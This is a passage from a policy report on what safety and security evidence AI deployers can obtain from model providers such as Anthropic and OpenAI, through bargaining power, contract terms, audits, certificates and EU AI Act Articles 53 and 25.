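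Microsoft began cancelling most of its Claude Code licences to save money, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Is Experiencing Its First Deflationary Shock*. Large customers do leave, which makes their threats to leave credible. Some customers also seem to want fewer safeguards. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some Claude users objected to the guardrails on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, when it came out in early June. A provider that listened only to its customers might therefore loosen its filters.

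Software contracts are also getting shorter. *Companies are signing shorter, costly software contracts* (IT Brew, 2026) reports a January 2026 poll in which 48% of 283 respondents had signed shorter software contracts to keep up with new AI tools. In another poll, 49% of 380 respondents had seen prices at least 25% higher on such contracts. Both polls surveyed a trade publication's audience, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that many firms will pay extra for the freedom to leave.

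Duolingo's chief engineering officer wants to move from one-year contracts to six-month ones because AI tools improve so quickly. Short contracts let a deployer ask for safety evidence every few months, while a car maker may get only one chance in the life of a car model. But they also weaken the deployer's bargaining position, because a supplier has little reason to prepare a costly safety file for a customer that may soon leave. When Claude Code appeared, Duolingo "fast-tracked" its security review so that employees could start using it, rather than holding up the purchase until safety evidence arrived.

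### What a second provider adds

A second provider gives a deployer leverage only for tasks that the second provider's model can do. Many models can now do routine work. Mint reports that companies have moved some tasks to cheap open-weight models from China. One of them, GLM-5.2, matched leading American models at coding for about one-sixth the cost, according to its developer and benchmark trackers. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has said his company will pay Anthropic about $300 million this year. He wished for a "smart router" that would send easy questions to cheaper models, according to TechRadar's *The way we use and pay for AI is changing* (2026).

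A deployer that moves its easy tasks to a cheaper model saves money but may lose bargaining power with the provider of its best model. The tasks it leaves with that provider are the ones it can't easily move, and probably also the ones where an unnoticed mistake does the most harm. For example, a hospital software firm might use a cheaper model for appointment reminders and Claude for chart summaries. It would then have less business it could threaten to take from Anthropic, but it would still need to know what Claude leaves out of the summaries.

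Testing a second model also takes work. Suppose a firm has ten AI features and checks each with 300 sample charts, and a clinician spends five minutes on each result. One round of testing takes 250 hours with one model and 750 hours with three. These figures are invented, but testing time does multiply with the number of models. The firm has to repeat some of this testing whenever a provider changes a model, and it has to rewrite prompts that work well with one model but badly with another. AI agents need more testing because a small difference early in a task can change every later step. A firm that already has good automated tests can keep several models ready with much less work.

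An open-weight model gives the deployer a somewhat different outside option. The deployer can keep an unchanged copy on its own servers, where the developer can't withdraw it, and can test the model without filters. It must supply its own safeguards and staff, and it still depends on the developer for any account of the training. For bargaining, an adequate open model is enough. A deployer that already runs a tenth of its traffic on a tested copy can threaten to switch more believably than one that only sends a letter saying it is considering alternatives.

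The group of five in the bargaining example failed because capacity was scarce, and real deployers face the same problem. Demand for Claude Code was so strong in spring 2026 that Anthropic had frequent outages and ran short of computing power. Anthropic still warns that it may fail to serve customers adequately if it can't secure enough.

By autumn, bargaining power may have shifted towards buyers. In August and September, Ramp's customers used more tokens (the units of text providers charge for) but spent hardly any more on them. Kharazian thinks falling prices are the main reason. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing power and related infrastructure. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that it must pay under the contracts it can't cancel even if it doesn't use the capacity. Losing a customer would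 hurt a provider much more if its machines were idle. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in one quarter, so its machines were probably still busy.

### Faults that two models share

Some deployers use a second model to check the first. This works well only if the two models fail on different cases. Suppose each model omits an allergy from 2% of chart summaries. If their omissions are unrelated, both miss the allergy in 4 charts out of 10,000. If the second model also misses the allergy in half of the charts where the first does, both miss it in 100 charts, or 25 times as many.

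There is reason to expect some overlap, because AI providers can share suppliers. According to Cen and colleagues' map, Scale AI, which prepares training data, has worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. If its staff mislabelled medical text, the errors could in principle reach models from several of these companies. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) calls such connections "hidden interactions". A firm usually knows its direct suppliers, but it may not know that two of them used the same data.

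A deployer can measure the overlap in two models' failures without anyone's permission by running both on the same thousand charts and counting the charts where both fail. It would need the providers' help to learn why they fail, or whether the next version of either model will share the fault. Using several suppliers therefore reduces its need for safety evidence less than the number of suppliers suggests.

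### When a provider switches a model off

The US order of June 2026 that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers may have affected American customers too. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that "the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone". "Them" probably refers to the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) tags together with export restrictions.

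If Karstens is right, buying through a cloud platform did not protect deployers from losing the model. A deployer with accounts at both Amazon and Google would have lost it on both. To keep its product running, it would have needed another provider's model or an older one from Anthropic. Karstens says that teams that had planned for a model to become unavailable "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble.

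Many firms may be poorly prepared to lose their main AI vendor. In a Zapier poll of 500 American executives, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if that vendor shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells software that connects many companies' tools, so it has an interest in making people worry about depending on a single vendor. The executives were also guessing about an event that most of them had never tested.

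The order came from the government, and Anthropic lost sales by obeying it. Even so, it shows how completely a provider controls the product after the sale. A provider can also change the service without shutting it off. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A consultant writing in TechRadar says some customers' bills rose by as much as 27% while the list price stayed the same. A deployer can see such a change on its invoice, but a change to a safety filter might not appear there.

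Diversification is therefore a good defence against losing service, and most of the advice to buyers after the prospectus addressed that risk. Karstens would manage it by using several suppliers and doing his own monitoring, and he puts little weight on questionnaires. Charles Radclyffe, who runs the software company EA Global AI, would also ask providers what notice they give before major model changes. A customer with a ready substitute can more easily insist on an answer, but it also has less reason to do so.

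### Explanations that pass through intermediaries

Even when a provider explains its model well, the explanation may not reach the deployer intact. Hopkins and colleagues studied this problem with mathematics and experiments, using a case study of chains of AI components in which someone, such as a regulator, requires an explanation of the final decision. They found that explanations became less faithful as the chain grew longer or wider, with more components feeding into the result.

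One of their examples of a supply chain is a hiring tool that uses a score produced by three other programs. The first reads the text in a scanned CV, the second extracts the facts, and the third scores the candidate. If the first program misreads "2021" as "2011", the candidate could seem to have been out of work for ten years. The hiring tool's explanation, that the candidate was rejected because of a low score, would be accurate. So would the scoring program's explanation, that the score was low because of a long gap in employment. But neither would reveal the scanning error. To find it, the employer would have to trace the decision back through three suppliers.

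Losses can add up quickly. If each of three explanations captures 90% of what mattered at its own step, and the losses are independent, the employer ends up with about 73%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a clinic at the end of a long chain should probably ask for the provider's original document as well as the vendor's summary.

The case study concerns explanations of individual decisions, so it is indirect evidence about safety documents. A system card can pass through ten firms unchanged if each forwards the whole file, but it becomes less useful as each firm adds prompts, filters and data that the card doesn't cover.

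In Hopkins and colleagues' second case study, making an upstream model meet one definition of fairness changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in models built on it, even when the downstream developers used a different definition. The researchers point out that a downstream firm may be unable to undo an upstream choice and may have to change suppliers to reach its own goals. A deployer that knew about the choice beforehand could have picked another model.

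### Industrial and AI supply compared

An AI provider decides what its product should do, and the deployer adds instructions later, whereas a pin maker works to the car maker's drawing. The deployer therefore has no specification to hold the provider to unless it negotiates one. It can still write a specification for its own product, for example that every summary must list all the allergies in the patient's chart. Buyers of catalogue chips are in a similar position.

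Most deployers matter far less to an AI provider than a car maker does to its pin supplier, but the five largest are in a better position than many industrial buyers, including avionics makers.

AI models change faster than physical parts, so a model's test report goes out of date much sooner than a pin's approval file. But that speed also lets a provider correct a fault for all its customers in an afternoon, whereas in the Takata recalls each car had to be brought in individually.

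Deployers have much better access to samples than buyers of physical parts do. A firm can put 10,000 questions to a model over a weekend for a modest sum, whereas every test of an airbag inflator uses one up. However, passing a test proves less for a model than for a simple part such as a pin, because the standards are vaguer and the test can miss rare errors.

A deployer like Elation can also replace a supplier more easily than a car maker, which has to approve the new part from scratch. This advantage is smaller when the deployer uses agents or fine-tuned models.

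A deployer has no stock of answers to draw on, so when the provider switches off a model, products that rely on it stop within seconds, unless the deployer has a substitute or runs an open-weight model itself. By comparison, if a pin maker stops deliveries to a car maker after a dispute, the factory still has some stock to use, and the pins already in cars stay there.

AI providers can compete with their own customers, whereas a pin maker is unlikely to start selling cars. Anthropic sells Claude Code alongside other firms' coding tools that run on Claude, and Karstens sees AI vendors moving deeper into everyday office work. A deployer that sends its provider detailed safety questions about a planned product may therefore reveal its plans to a future rival. An independent auditor who keeps the deployer's questions confidential would reduce this problem.

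Investing in a provider can give a deployer access that ordinary customers don't have. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 for a stake of about 11%, according to the documents behind Cen and colleagues' map. It also agreed to explore using Mistral's models in its products and operations, and gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, which lets it advise on technology decisions. The arrangement doesn't guarantee ASML safety documentation, but ASML has people at Mistral it can ask. Salesforce, with its $300 million bill, has also invested in Anthropic through its venture fund. Few deployers can afford such investments, and an investor, unlike an ordinary customer, has a reason to keep bad news about the provider quiet.

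The last difference is liability. Car makers and drug makers can cite their recall and audit duties when they ask for evidence, and banks and hospitals can make a similar case for AI used in their most important work. A retailer that uses a model to write advertisements has far less at stake, and its provider knows this. Providers also face some liability risk, and Anthropic lists product liability among the risks to its investors.

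| | Industrial buyer | AI deployer | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the specification | Usually the buyer; the seller for catalogue parts | The provider, for the model; the deployer, for its own product | Industrial buyer |
| Customer's share of sales | Often large in cars, small in avionics | About 5% on average for Anthropic's five largest; 0.003% at $1 million a year | Industrial buyer, except for the largest deployers |
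| Speed of product change | Years between versions; slow and costly repairs | Weeks; evidence expires early, but fixes reach everyone fast | Depends on whether the buyer needs lasting evidence or a quick fix |
| Testability | Clear tolerances, but some tests destroy the sample and miss ageing | Cheap, plentiful tests, but vague standards and rare errors | AI deployer for access to samples; industrial buyer for clear results |
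| Replacing the supplier | New part needs full approval | Days or weeks for simple uses, longer for agents | AI deployer |
| Remote withdrawal | Supplier can stop deliveries but can't remove parts | Provider can stop the product at once | Industrial buyer, unless the deployer runs an open-weight model |
| Supplier as competitor | Unlikely for a maker of simple parts | Common in coding tools and office software | Industrial buyer |
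| Cross-investment | Played no visible part in the car, drug and avionics cases | Gives a few rich deployers a voice, with mixed motives | AI deployer, if it can afford a stake |
| Liability | Recall and audit duties make the buyer's demands believable | Strong pressure in banking and medicine, weak in many other uses | Industrial buyer |

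## What AI contracts and certificates give deployers

Banks and drug makers can cite a rule when they ask a supplier for evidence. Most other deployers have only their contract, and small ones probably never negotiate it. A firm can accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* just by starting to use the service. The terms incorporate a data processing addendum, which covers how Anthropic handles personal data that customers send it. OpenAI's business terms follow the same pattern. Both companies put the customer's audit right in the addendum, so that right mainly serves to protect personal data.

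### Who may audit the provider

Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 24 February 2025, lets a customer audit Anthropic or appoint an auditor to do so. The two sides must first agree on the scope, dates and security arrangements. The customer pays for the audit and covers Anthropic's reasonable costs, unless data protection law requires the audit or a security breach prompted it. Anthropic will send its outside auditors' reports on request, but no clause lets it offer a report in place of an audit.

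OpenAI (2025) gives customers narrower audit rights in its current addendum, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and allows an audit only to the extent that data protection law requires one. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires such contracts to allow audits, so European customers have a firmer right than customers in places with weaker laws. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its auditors' reports instead.

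The current addendum also limits customers to one audit a year. OpenAI's earlier *Data processing addendum* (2024) had no such limit on inspections. Because the current clause, unlike Anthropic's, has no exception for new problems, a customer that audited OpenAI in January and learned of a leak in June would have to wait until the next January to audit again.

OpenAI asks for more when it is the buyer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) entitle it to review a supplier's relevant books, records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. Suppliers must also warn OpenAI before any material change to their systems that could affect OpenAI's data, and make reasonable efforts to answer its security questionnaires.

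| | Anthropic's customers | OpenAI's customers | OpenAI as a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | The customer or its auditor | The customer or its auditor | OpenAI or its auditor |
| When | On written request, once both sides agree on the details | On written request, if data protection law requires it | With reasonable notice |
| How often | Once a year; sooner if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator requires it | Once a year | No stated limit |
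| Who pays | The customer, usually including Anthropic's costs | The customer | Not stated |
| What the audit covers | Relevant controls and compliance with the data addendum | Handling of personal data | Compliance with OpenAI's security requirements |
| Can a report replace it? | No clause allows this | Yes, a summary, where the law permits | No clause allows this |

The last column lists what OpenAI asks of its suppliers. A supplier with as much bargaining power as Nvidia may well refuse some of it, but OpenAI evidently thinks a customer can inspect a technology company without ruining it.

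### Whether the audit reaches the model

The addendum allows audits of OpenAI only when they are necessary to confirm that it handles the customer's personal data as promised. That rules out audits of its model evaluations, its safeguards and nearly everything about training. But because OpenAI promises to use this data only to deliver the service, an auditor could reasonably check that none of it had ended up in a training set.

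Anthropic's wording is looser. A customer may audit Anthropic's "applicable controls", and the addendum describes procedures for testing, approving and monitoring changes to technology that processes customer data. Claude and the filters around it process customer data, so a deployer's lawyer could argue that an auditor may ask who approved a filter change and how Anthropic tested it.

The argument is decent, but Anthropic has to agree to the audit's scope and could reply that these procedures concern data security. Even if the deployer won, the auditor would learn only whether Anthropic had followed its procedure, not whether chart summaries still include every allergy.

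The duty to report incidents has the same limits. Anthropic must tell customers about a security breach within 48 hours of learning of it, and OpenAI must do so "without undue delay". In both contracts, the duty covers breaches that expose, alter or destroy personal data. If an update made a model drop allergies from summaries, no data would have leaked, so a firm like Elation couldn't rely on either clause to hear about it.

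### Reports that the customer can't pass on

A customer that obtains a report has little freedom to share it. Anthropic lets customers share its confidential information only with employees, agents and advisers who need it. OpenAI has similar rules, and it treats the results of a customer's audit as OpenAI's confidential information even though the customer paid for the audit.

A software vendor therefore can't simply forward a confidential security report from Anthropic to the hospitals that buy its product. The hospitals would have to get the report from Anthropic or rely on the vendor's summary, if Anthropic permits one.

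The limits on sharing also seriously hinder pooled audits. Anthropic lets a customer use audit results only to meet regulatory audit requirements or to confirm compliance with the addendum. Five deployers that wanted to share one audit would need Anthropic's permission to exchange the findings. Anthropic can also refuse an audit if "a similar Audit" took place in the previous twelve months, and it is unclear from the clause whose audit counts. If any customer's audit counts, one audit could allow Anthropic to refuse all other customers for the next twelve months. Deployers could use that reading to support a proposal for a single shared audit, like the one European banks made to Amazon.

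A deployer that buys through a cloud platform has a second set of terms, so it should find out before signing whether the platform or the AI provider owes it each document.

### Suspension and changes to the service

Anthropic may suspend a customer if the customer or its users break Anthropic's rules. It may also suspend service if it reasonably believes that the service is at risk, that the law forbids it to serve the customer, or that doing so would materially raise its costs. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. Anthropic can end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, while a customer can end it immediately.

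Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but its Commercial Terms don't include that promise. The terms and the documents they incorporate form the entire agreement between the parties. Unless one of those documents includes the promise, a customer that needs the 60 days would need to have it written into its contract. The Commercial Terms also have no clause on changes to a model or its filters. Anthropic can change the terms themselves by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days.

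OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 requires the company to notify a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and leaving takes another 30 days. The wording of this exit clause is the same in the copy of the newer agreement, dated 1 January 2026, quoted in *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page in ConductAtlas' archive of online terms.

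Five days is very little time for retesting. In the earlier invented example, a firm needed 250 hours of a clinician's time to retest its ten AI features with one model. To finish within five working days, it would need more than six clinicians doing nothing else. Whether the clause applies also depends on what counts as reduced functionality. A stricter filter that refuses notes about overdoses might qualify, but a looser filter probably wouldn't, because it would let the service do more.

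### Warranties and the customer's own tests

Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and doesn't promise that the answers are accurate or complete. The customer has to judge whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. The contract also requires the customer to tell its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. For example, a software vendor that sells AI-generated summaries to a clinic must give the doctors this warning.

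OpenAI disclaims accuracy too, but in the May 2025 agreement it warrants that its services will conform in all material respects with their documentation. It defines documentation loosely, as the documentation it provides to customers or makes public, which might include a system card. If it does, a false statement in the card about a safeguard could be a breach of contract. OpenAI could answer that "documentation" means technical manuals, so a careful buyer would have the system card named in the contract.

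Even if a customer's claim succeeds, both companies generally limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and with some exceptions they exclude lost profits. A vendor that pays Anthropic $1 million a year could recover at most about $1 million, even if many hospitals sued the vendor over a faulty summary.

Copyright is the main exception. Anthropic will defend paying customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, including claims about the data it used for training. Customers get this protection without learning what data Anthropic used. No similar protection applies if a patient is harmed because an allergy was left out.

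Customers of either company can test ordinary performance as much as they like, but testing the safeguards is harder. The May 2025 agreement bars OpenAI's customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". A normal way to test a model's filters is to try to trick the model into ignoring them, but a deployer that did this without OpenAI's agreement could lose its access, whereas a buyer of car parts can break one without the supplier's permission.

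Anthropic's Commercial Terms neither forbid nor expressly allow customers to publish their test results, but the terms incorporate a usage policy and service terms that customers should also check. OpenAI has a separate policy on sharing and publication, and its May 2025 agreement prohibits public statements about the business relationship without written permission. That prohibition might discourage a deployer from announcing how often the model failed in its product.

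Anthropic is much keener on publicity. Its contract lets it name a customer publicly unless the customer opts out, and the customer must consider "in good faith" any request for an executive's quote about why it chose Anthropic. Elation's praise may have come about this way. A customer can refuse to give a quote or ask for a test report in exchange, but Anthropic can request the quote without offering anything in return.

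### What the standard terms provide

Of the six kinds of evidence that a firm like Elation would want, these terms provide some much more fully than others. The table covers Anthropic's Commercial Terms and data addendum, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and current data addendum.

| What the deployer wants | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results with test conditions | No right | No right |
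| Known failures | A general warning that answers may be false | A general disclaimer of accuracy |
| Changes to safeguards | No right to notice | Notice only if functionality drops materially |
| Updates and retirements | No notice period in these documents | Notice only if functionality drops materially |
| Incidents | Breaches of personal data, within 48 hours | Breaches of personal data, without undue delay |
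| Security evidence | Auditors' reports, a summary of yearly penetration tests and a right to audit | Auditors' reports once a year and a limited right to audit |

Under their contracts, deployers get good evidence about security but almost none about the model's behaviour. Providers may publish or volunteer more, and the law may require more.

Deployers get even less for products still in testing. OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude beta services from its indemnities, and the May 2025 agreement says these services haven't had the same security measures and auditing as its other services. A deployer that uses a feature in beta may therefore lose evidence from security audits, the one kind it can normally expect.

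### What the certificates examine

Most of the reports that providers share are about information security. The company being assessed pays an accounting firm to produce a SOC 2 report. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period of months, so a Type 2 report is more useful to request.

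A SOC 2 auditor might test how a provider controls software changes by checking that someone reviewed and approved each change in a sample. If one of those changes made the model refuse notes about overdoses, the control would still pass because someone had approved the change.

Auditors assess processing integrity, meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately, against the company's own commitments. Although this sounds closer to what a clinic needs, a provider that disclaims all accuracy leaves the auditor very few commitments to check.

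ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. An organisation pays a certification body to check that it has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects on people, and acts on what it finds. The standard sets no minimum score for any model. A provider could know that its model omits allergies when summarising long patient charts, record the risk, decide that it is acceptable and keep its certificate. A customer that sees only the certificate wouldn't learn of that decision.

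AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up. Its assessments test how an agent behaves and check policies and controls, so they could show that a scheduling agent leaks patient records when someone tricks it. The firm seeking the certificate, usually the one that built the agent, pays for the assessment. The tests examine the finished agent, so they don't reveal how the provider trained the underlying model or what the provider's own evaluations found. The results also become less informative when the provider changes that model.

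A deployer could sensibly ask for all three, since they cover different things. Even together, they would not cover the provider's dangerous-capability tests, the strength of its safeguards across all uses, or any training run it hasn't disclosed. Brundage and colleagues designed their assurance levels to cover such matters.

### Insurers and the firms that build agents

The start-up behind AIUC-1 also links certification to insurance for AI agents. This is a sound idea because an insurer that must pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how likely they are, and it can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them.

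That pressure falls first on the firm that builds the agent. It would reach the provider only if the builder demanded evidence about the model, and Anthropic's terms make even the evidence the builder can get hard to use. The terms permit two uses of audit results, and satisfying an insurer is not one of them. The builder would probably also need permission to share a confidential security report with an insurer, because an insurer is not clearly its employee, agent or adviser.

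Insurers could still influence providers indirectly if they charged less to insure agents built on well-documented models. Builders would then have a financial reason to choose those models, without having to negotiate audit rights. There is little public evidence so far that insurance has changed what any provider discloses.

### What larger customers get

Negotiated contracts are mostly confidential, and the largest buyers may have better terms than the standard ones. Anthropic allows amendments that both sides sign. OpenAI's terms ban public statements about the agreement, so a customer with a better deal can't freely disclose it. DORA requires a European bank that uses a model for a critical function to have audit terms that go well beyond the standard ones, so the bank presumably has to negotiate.

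The US government's terms are a rare public example. The reseller Carahsoft publishes a version of OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, marked as approved by the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, on 30 April 2026. OpenAI can't materially reduce an agency's services without the agency's consent. If it discontinues a service, it must refund the unused part of the fee. If it suspends an agency for breaking the company's rules, the agency can use the government's disputes procedure.

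This is weak evidence of buying power, because OpenAI attributes most of these changes to procurement law. OpenAI must report a breach of personal data to federal customers within 72 hours, an improvement that isn't on its list of legally required changes. Its ordinary customers have no fixed deadline. The 72-hour deadline may be a concession to a large buyer, but a modest one, since Anthropic promises everyone notice within 48 hours and OpenAI requires the same of its own suppliers.

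The audit clause matches the one in OpenAI's standard addendum word for word. This agreement gives federal agencies no right to see evaluations or examine safeguards, although the government may learn about them in other ways, such as by testing models itself.

The government did obtain more security. OpenAI runs a separate environment for agencies that meets the requirements of FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, and warns that new features may arrive there late as a result. In return, agencies take on duties such as having a person review any code the models write before it goes into production. As with the European banks, the buyer could cite an official requirement, and the supplier adapted its product to meet it.

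A deployer without such a requirement can still ask for clauses that place little burden on the provider and don't require it to open its training records. The best one to request is probably advance notice of material changes to models and filters, since OpenAI already expects its suppliers to warn it of changes that could affect its data. A deployer could also ask for thirty days to test an update before deciding whether to leave, permission to test the safeguards under agreed conditions, and the right to share reports with its customers and insurer.

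## Legal rights of deployers to information from AI providers

In the European Union, some deployers have a right to information about a model even if their contract doesn't mention it. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires providers to document their models for companies that build products on them. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Companies that build high-risk products will have stronger claims to information, but not before December 2027.

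### Who counts as a downstream provider

Under the Act, a company that builds an AI product and sells it under its own name is a provider of an AI system, even if the model inside it belongs to another company. A deployer only uses an AI system. If Elation sold its software in Europe, the Act would treat Elation as a provider and the clinics as deployers. This report still uses "provider" alone for a company that develops the model, such as Anthropic, and uses "downstream provider" for a company that builds on the model.

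Downstream providers have a right to documentation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* uses the term "downstream providers" for companies that "intend to integrate" a model into their AI systems. The word "intend" covers firms that haven't chosen a model yet, so a software vendor can ask two rival providers for their documentation and compare the two sets before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

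A clinic that buys a vendor's finished software does not integrate the model itself, so it has no such claim on the model's provider and must ask the vendor instead. The same goes for an accounting firm whose staff use ChatGPT. A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff on another company's model probably counts as a downstream provider, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service as well as those it sells.

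A firm that fine-tunes a model may become the legal provider of the new version, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026). *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, expects very few firms that modify models to have a provider's duties. But fine-tuning gives a firm more reason to want the original provider's safety evidence. The same paper cites research in which training on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. To check for this, a firm would ideally repeat the original provider's safety tests on its modified version.

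### What every downstream provider can ask for

Article 53 has applied since August 2025. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to write documentation for downstream providers, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act. It must also cover the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. A firm that wanted to build chart summaries could use them as follows:

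| What the provider must document | What the firm learns |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of system the model can go into | Whether the provider means the model for work like this |
| Acceptable use policies | Whether the provider's rules forbid the product |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is, and where the firm can get it |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software, where applicable | How the model could work with the records system |
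| Versions of relevant software, where applicable | Which versions the firm's engineers need |
| Architecture and number of parameters | How large the model is, which matters little to a firm that rents it |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether the model can read a scanned letter as well as typed notes |
| Licence | What the firm may do with the model |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | How to build the model into the product |
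| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | How long a chart can be before the firm has to split it |
| Data for training, testing and validation, where applicable, including its type, origin and curation | Whether the data included medical text, and how the provider selected it |

Most of this information helps an engineer connect the model or a lawyer check that the firm is allowed to use it. The last row is more relevant to safety, but a provider might answer it in very general terms, such as "licensed medical publications". The list includes none of the six kinds of evidence that a firm like Elation would want, which range from evaluation results to incident reports.

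The list is only a minimum, so a firm can still rely on the broader wording. If a provider knows that its model drops items from very long charts and doesn't tell the firm, the firm could argue that it lacks a good understanding of the model's limitations. This argument seems strong for a serious fault that the provider already knows about. It is weaker for full test results, because the provider could describe the limitation in a sentence without revealing how it found the problem. Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and in practice the provider is the first to decide what qualifies.

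Article 53 requires providers to keep their documentation current, but it doesn't require them to tell anyone when they revise it. A provider that posts a new version on its website has arguably made it available, so deployers have to keep checking for changes. A provider might also argue that the filters around a model are not part of the model, in which case it could make a filter stricter without revising the documentation. Article 53 itself sets no deadline for answering a customer's question, so a deployer would do well to put one in its contract.

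A provider doesn't have to give downstream providers this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risks of the most advanced models. A deployer that moves to a smaller open model to gain bargaining power may therefore lose a legal right to information, though it can test its own copy as thoroughly as it likes.

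### What only the authorities receive

Article 53 requires providers to document the model's training, testing and evaluation results in a separate file, which they must give to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The public gets a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They report on these matters to the AI Office.

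Customers have no right to see either the file or the reports. Confidentiality rules also cover whatever an authority obtains under Article 53, so an official who reads an alarming test result can't simply forward it to the firms that use the model. If the authority makes the provider fix the fault, customers benefit without knowing it. Banks get slightly more information from the supervision of cloud companies, since the European Central Bank says it will warn affected banks of risks found at their suppliers.

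The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also separates the two kinds of information. It is a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. In the Transparency chapter, signatories commit to keep model documentation up to date and to provide relevant information to downstream providers and the AI Office. A separate chapter on safety and security covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk.

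For a customer, the Code's main value is that signatories have publicly agreed to provide documentation, so they can't easily treat a request for it as unusual. But a signature doesn't prove that the documentation is good. Under Article 53, providers can use the Code to show compliance only until a European technical standard replaces it, and only following the standard will create a legal presumption that they comply. A provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, but it must still comply with Article 53.

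### Supplier agreements for high-risk products

The Act sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applications. A company that sells such software must manage the software's risks, show that it is accurate enough, keep logs, monitor it after the sale and report serious incidents. The seller can't do all of this alone if another company controls the model the software uses.

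Article 25 therefore requires the company to sign a written agreement with its suppliers. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, explicitly names suppliers of AI models. The agreement must specify the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the company needs to comply fully with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting the developer.

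The parties decide what goes into the agreement, so Article 25 gives the company something closer to a right to negotiate than a right to any particular document. But the provider can't satisfy the article with an empty agreement. Schnurr argues that once a provider falls within the article's scope, the two sides can't waive the provider's duties by contract. That would help small firms most, since they would otherwise have to accept the provider's standard terms.

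These rights are not in force yet. Article 25 belongs to the same part of the Act as the high-risk duties, which, according to the National Law Review, the Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. But Schnurr reports that companies are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk rules, and a firm that signs a two-year contract now may need the extra terms before the contract expires.

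Schnurr wrote his paper for CERRE, a Brussels research centre, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says these companies bear no responsibility for the content. Some of them would owe information under Article 25, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow. Even so, his lists of what suppliers might share together cover most of what a deployer would want, though they are proposals with no legal force.

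| What the deployer wants | Article 53, for any downstream provider | Article 25, for high-risk products, on Schnurr's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results with test conditions | Not listed; authorities can request them | Average performance, how much it varies, and how the provider measured it |
| Known failures | Only what a "good understanding" of the model's limits requires | Errors that may arise, and what can trigger them |
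| Changes to safeguards | Current documentation, but no duty to send notice | Significant changes in risks, limitations or vulnerabilities |
| Updates and retirements | Current documentation, but no notice period | Updates and patches when they become available; retirements not mentioned |
| Incidents | Not listed | Serious incidents involving the model, including those in other customers' products |
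| Security evidence | Not listed | Possible vulnerabilities and the safeguards against them |

The entry on incidents covers much more than the standard contracts, which cover only breaches of personal data. For example, if a model had rejected qualified applicants at one company, a maker of hiring software that uses the same model would learn of it before its own customers complained.

### How much a provider may refuse

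On Schnurr's reading, Article 25 requires a provider to answer a request only if the company needs the information for a specific duty it has under the Act. The maker of hiring software could ask how the model's accuracy varies between groups of applicants, because it must document its product's accuracy for the groups the product will affect. But it would have trouble showing that it needs the full details of how the model was trained.

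He worries that providers would otherwise face many broad or speculative requests. This concern is reasonable. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. If 18,000 customers each sent one question that took an hour to answer, answering them all would take about ten people a year. But many of the questions would be the same, and a provider could publish one answer to each repeated question.

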